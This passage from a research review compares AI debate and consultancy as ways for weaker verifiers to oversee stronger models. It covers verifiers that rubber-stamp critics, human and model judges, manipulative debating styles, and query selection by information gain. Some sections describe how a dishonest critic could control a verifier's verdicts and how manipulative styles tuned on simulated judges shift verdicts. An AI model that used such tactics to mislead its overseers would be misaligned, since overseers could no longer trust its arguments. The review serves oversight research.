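The largest drop is for Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, a pair for which debate worked well. Some of the drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, since a critic is more likely to be wrong on hard ones. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the verifier is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic. This would have been hard to detect in the transcript review, which measured checking only where the verdict was right. If the verifier mostly copies the critic, its verdicts can be no better than the critic's, and a dishonest critic could control them.

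### The dispute over macro-F1

A commenter on the forum post objected that macro-F1 favours verifiers that accept and reject about equally often. Consultancy makes verifiers accept more, so debate could score higher without making them any better at telling right from wrong. The effect is real. If half of all solutions are right, a verifier that guesses at random scores 0.50 if it accepts half of them and 0.40 if it accepts 90%. (The commenter gave 0.18 for the second case, which overstates the problem.)

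In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated how large this effect would be in their data. For Qwen3.5-122B / 35B on code, the verifier accepted 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Accepting solutions at random at these rates would give 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, but the measured difference was 14 points. They also reported that debate raised plain accuracy by 7.6 points in this case, by about 11 points on both logic rows, and by 2.5 and 5.0 points on the two mathematics rows where they claim a gain. The objection therefore doesn't overturn the result, but the gains look smaller in plain accuracy.

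The commenter's other objection, which seems more important here, is that a critic is not an opponent if it may agree with the proposer. The commenter called the procedure a "scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial. Their experiments vary who argues, with all the evidence visible, so they don't show what happens when someone who benefits from a wrong verdict selects the evidence.

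A critic also uses extra computation, which might have helped if spent differently. Elasky and colleagues tried adding a second independent consultant on the code problems, but this did not close the gap to debate for Qwen3.5-122B / 35B. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) argues that any procedure with several roles needs such a comparison. It cites earlier work on a different kind of debate, in which copies of one model read each other's answers and revise their own. Most of the apparent gain there came from taking a majority vote over the copies' first answers.

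### People who hear one adviser or two

Between 2022 and 2024, several teams tested verifiers on questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Short debates didn't help people at first, but later debates beat consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that more persuasive debaters made verifiers more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

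Newer studies test whether this holds for people who already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks". Each person gave an answer, questioned one or two AI advisers over three rounds, and then answered again. The advisers could cite reference sources. In consultancy, the single adviser was randomly assigned to argue for or against the truth.

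| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (448 sessions) | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy (448 sessions) | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy when the adviser was right | 62% | 84% |
| Consultancy when the adviser was wrong | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows combine the study's separate figures for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the person's first answer. They show that people moved strongly towards whatever the adviser said, and that the effects of right and wrong advice roughly cancelled out because the adviser was wrong about half the time.

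Consultancy's low average accuracy therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If people reacted the same way to advisers who were right 90% of the time, their verdicts would be right about 79% of the time, which is better than with debate. Consultancy and debate would be equally accurate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time.

However, debate looks better as a training signal, because a model trained to win gains more by arguing for the truth in a debate than as a lone adviser. A lone adviser convinced people 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, a difference of 21 points. In debate, the true side won 70% of the time and the false side 30%, a difference of 40 points.

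Debate's advantage over consultancy was mostly among people with mainstream views. Their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate. Among sceptics, accuracy rose with both procedures, and the final difference of 4.7 points between the two was not statistically significant.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, only slightly worse than people did with debate.

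The advisers in this study chose which sources to cite, so changing who argued also changed who selected the evidence. The study therefore can't separate the effect of hearing an opponent's argument from the effect of seeing the opponent's sources.

### When people gain and models do not

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using unfamiliar scientific and technical topics such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and each debater had three short turns. Across five experiments, 507 people took part. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

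With debate, the share of people who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise with debate is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, and a final difference of nine points between groups of that size could easily be chance. The debate group also started lower, so its share would have risen towards 50% if some people had simply guessed again.

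Group votes were more accurate than individual answers. In Carro and colleagues' study, votes weighted by each person's confidence were 45.8% accurate before the debate and 65.3% accurate after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

Among language models, the results varied widely. These are for verifiers that were not told to hold any particular belief:

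| Verifier | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. The contrast in the paper's title calls for some caution, because most of these models started with far higher accuracy than the people and had less room to improve. Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold true or false beliefs, which brought their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged.

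Gemma's drop in accuracy matters most for oversight, because weak verifiers are the ones that need help. Gemma was right almost three times in four by itself, but did no better than a coin toss after hearing both sides. Rahman and colleagues had found a more encouraging result with AI verifiers that imitated particular people. These were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of verifier without a persona. It therefore seems too early to say that debate works for people and not for models, since the result depends on the task, the verifier and what the verifier already believes.

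### Style can move a verdict

The way a debater presents the same facts can change what people decide. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story they had not read. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect.

In most of the debates, one side used one of four manipulative styles, which were stressing its first point throughout, arguing at greater length, using technical jargon and committing logical fallacies. These styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six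 language models towards the manipulating side and none away from it. The result therefore shows how far a debater can move verdicts after testing its style on simulated verifiers, as a model would in effect do during training.

People were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but there were only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier. Averaged over both orders, people were right slightly more than half the time.

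Two other findings suggest ways to help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulating side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among people who explained their verdict, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling people to focus on physical evidence might not help as much, because those who did so unprompted may have been better at the task.

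Liu and colleagues varied how the debaters argued and kept the evidence almost constant, so their study measures a downside of letting interested parties present evidence. A verifier that reads the facts itself would avoid this downside, but it may have its own biases. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found in *Confirmation Bias* that people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

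### Models that choose their own questions

One way to guard against such habits is to calculate which question to ask. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, did this for language models playing 20 Questions, in which the player has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify an unknown animal, celebrity or thing. The model chooses each question by expected information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty. It has no list of possible targets, so it has to build one as it plays:

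1. It suggests targets that might fit the answers so far, then checks each one against every earlier answer and discards those that don't fit.
2. It suggests several possible questions.
3. For each question, it estimates how likely "yes" would be for each remaining target, and uses these estimates to calculate the information gain.
4. It asks the question with the highest gain.

The third step calculates a question's gain as the uncertainty about its answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the model knew the target. In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, the model is trying to identify a celebrity. For "Is this person European?", the gain is 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80, because the answer is hard to predict now but would be clear if the model knew who the person was. For "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?", the gain is only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because the answer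 would be almost as hard to predict even if the model knew. A simpler rule that picks the question with the most uncertain answer would rate the two almost equally.

Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 100 targets of each kind and allowed each method up to 20 questions. The table gives the average share of targets that the six models identified.

| How the model chooses its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
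|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what it thinks best | 35.8% | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| Reasons step by step before asking | 43.7% | 41.2% | 33.7% |
| Picks the most even split of the possible targets | 74.5% | 52.2% | 39.7% |
| Calculates the information gain | 85.5% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| Judges which candidate question is most informative, without calculating | 50.2% | 35.3% | 30.2% |
| Calculates the information gain, but doesn't discard targets that contradict earlier answers | 33.3% | 29.3% | 17.8% |

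Calculating the gain beat the even-split rule by 11 to 22 points, and more than doubled the success rate on animals and celebrities compared with asking the model for a good question. The last row shows how much this improvement depends on the model's beliefs. Language models often suggest targets that earlier answers have already ruled out, and calculating the gain from such a list did no better overall than no calculation.

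This is the clearest evidence in text that the choice of queries matters at a fixed budget. The evidence is limited, because the verifier always chooses the queries and only its rule for choosing them changes. Choudhury and colleagues didn't test random questions or a fixed list. The player also has to find an answer rather than judge someone else's, and the model that answers the questions has no reason to mislead. In the debates about invented worlds, language models chose their queries by their own judgement, the approach that does poorly in this table. Nobody seems to have tested whether choosing them by calculated information gain would have made those few queries more useful.

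### Buying checks by their value to the decision

*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking a stronger model's claims. A model gives 16 answers to a question about a medical image, and a verifier has to pick the best one. The verifier can't reliably judge whole answers, but it can check particular claims in them, such as which organ the image shows. When answers disagree about a claim, a single check can raise the scores of some and lower the scores of others.

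In the best case, this saves many checks. If 64 answers cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, checking the six claims identifies the right answer. Checking whole answers one at a time takes 60 checks to be at least 95% sure of finding it.

The verifier has a budget of 16 units. A simple structured check uses 1 unit, asking a model about a single claim uses 4, and asking about a whole answer uses 8. For each check, the verifier calculates how much seeing the result would raise the best answer's score on average, then divides this by the number of units the check uses. A check that couldn't change which answer is best therefore has a value of zero, even if it would reveal a lot.

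The gains from choosing checks by their value were small. The table gives them in percentage points of accuracy, relative to checking random claims with the same budget and to taking the most common of the 16 answers without any checks.

| Questions | Compared with random checks (95% interval) | Compared with no checks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | +1.11 (0.43 to 1.80) | +0.26 (−0.47 to 0.99) |
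| PathVQA | +0.29 (−0.09 to 0.68) | +0.43 (0.05 to 0.81) |
| PMC-VQA | +0.22 (−0.18 to 0.61) | +0.58 (0.19 to 0.97) |
| MedXpertQA-MM | +0.35 (−0.20 to 0.90) | +0.40 (−0.15 to 0.95) |

Choosing checks by their value clearly beat no checks on PathVQA and PMC-VQA, but only by about half a point. It clearly beat random checks only on VQA-Med, where random checks did worse than no checks. The comparison with random checks also isn't quite fair, because the random method could check only single claims, while the other could also have whole answers judged. When Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same options on MedXpertQA-MM, the gain over random checks fell from 0.35 to 0.15 points. They also estimated the reliability of each kind of check on the same questions they used to test the methods, which may make the results look better than they are.

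The main problem seems to be that the checks themselves were poor. Zhang and colleagues score each type of check from 0 to 1 by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 means not at all. Asking a model about a single claim scored between 0.50 and 0.54. At 0.54, a favourable result raises the odds that an answer is right by a factor of only about 1.2, so no way of choosing among such checks can achieve much.

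Better checks also would not help when all 16 answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA-MM, the most common answer was wrong for 1,333 questions, and for 706 of these, none of the model's 16 answers was right.
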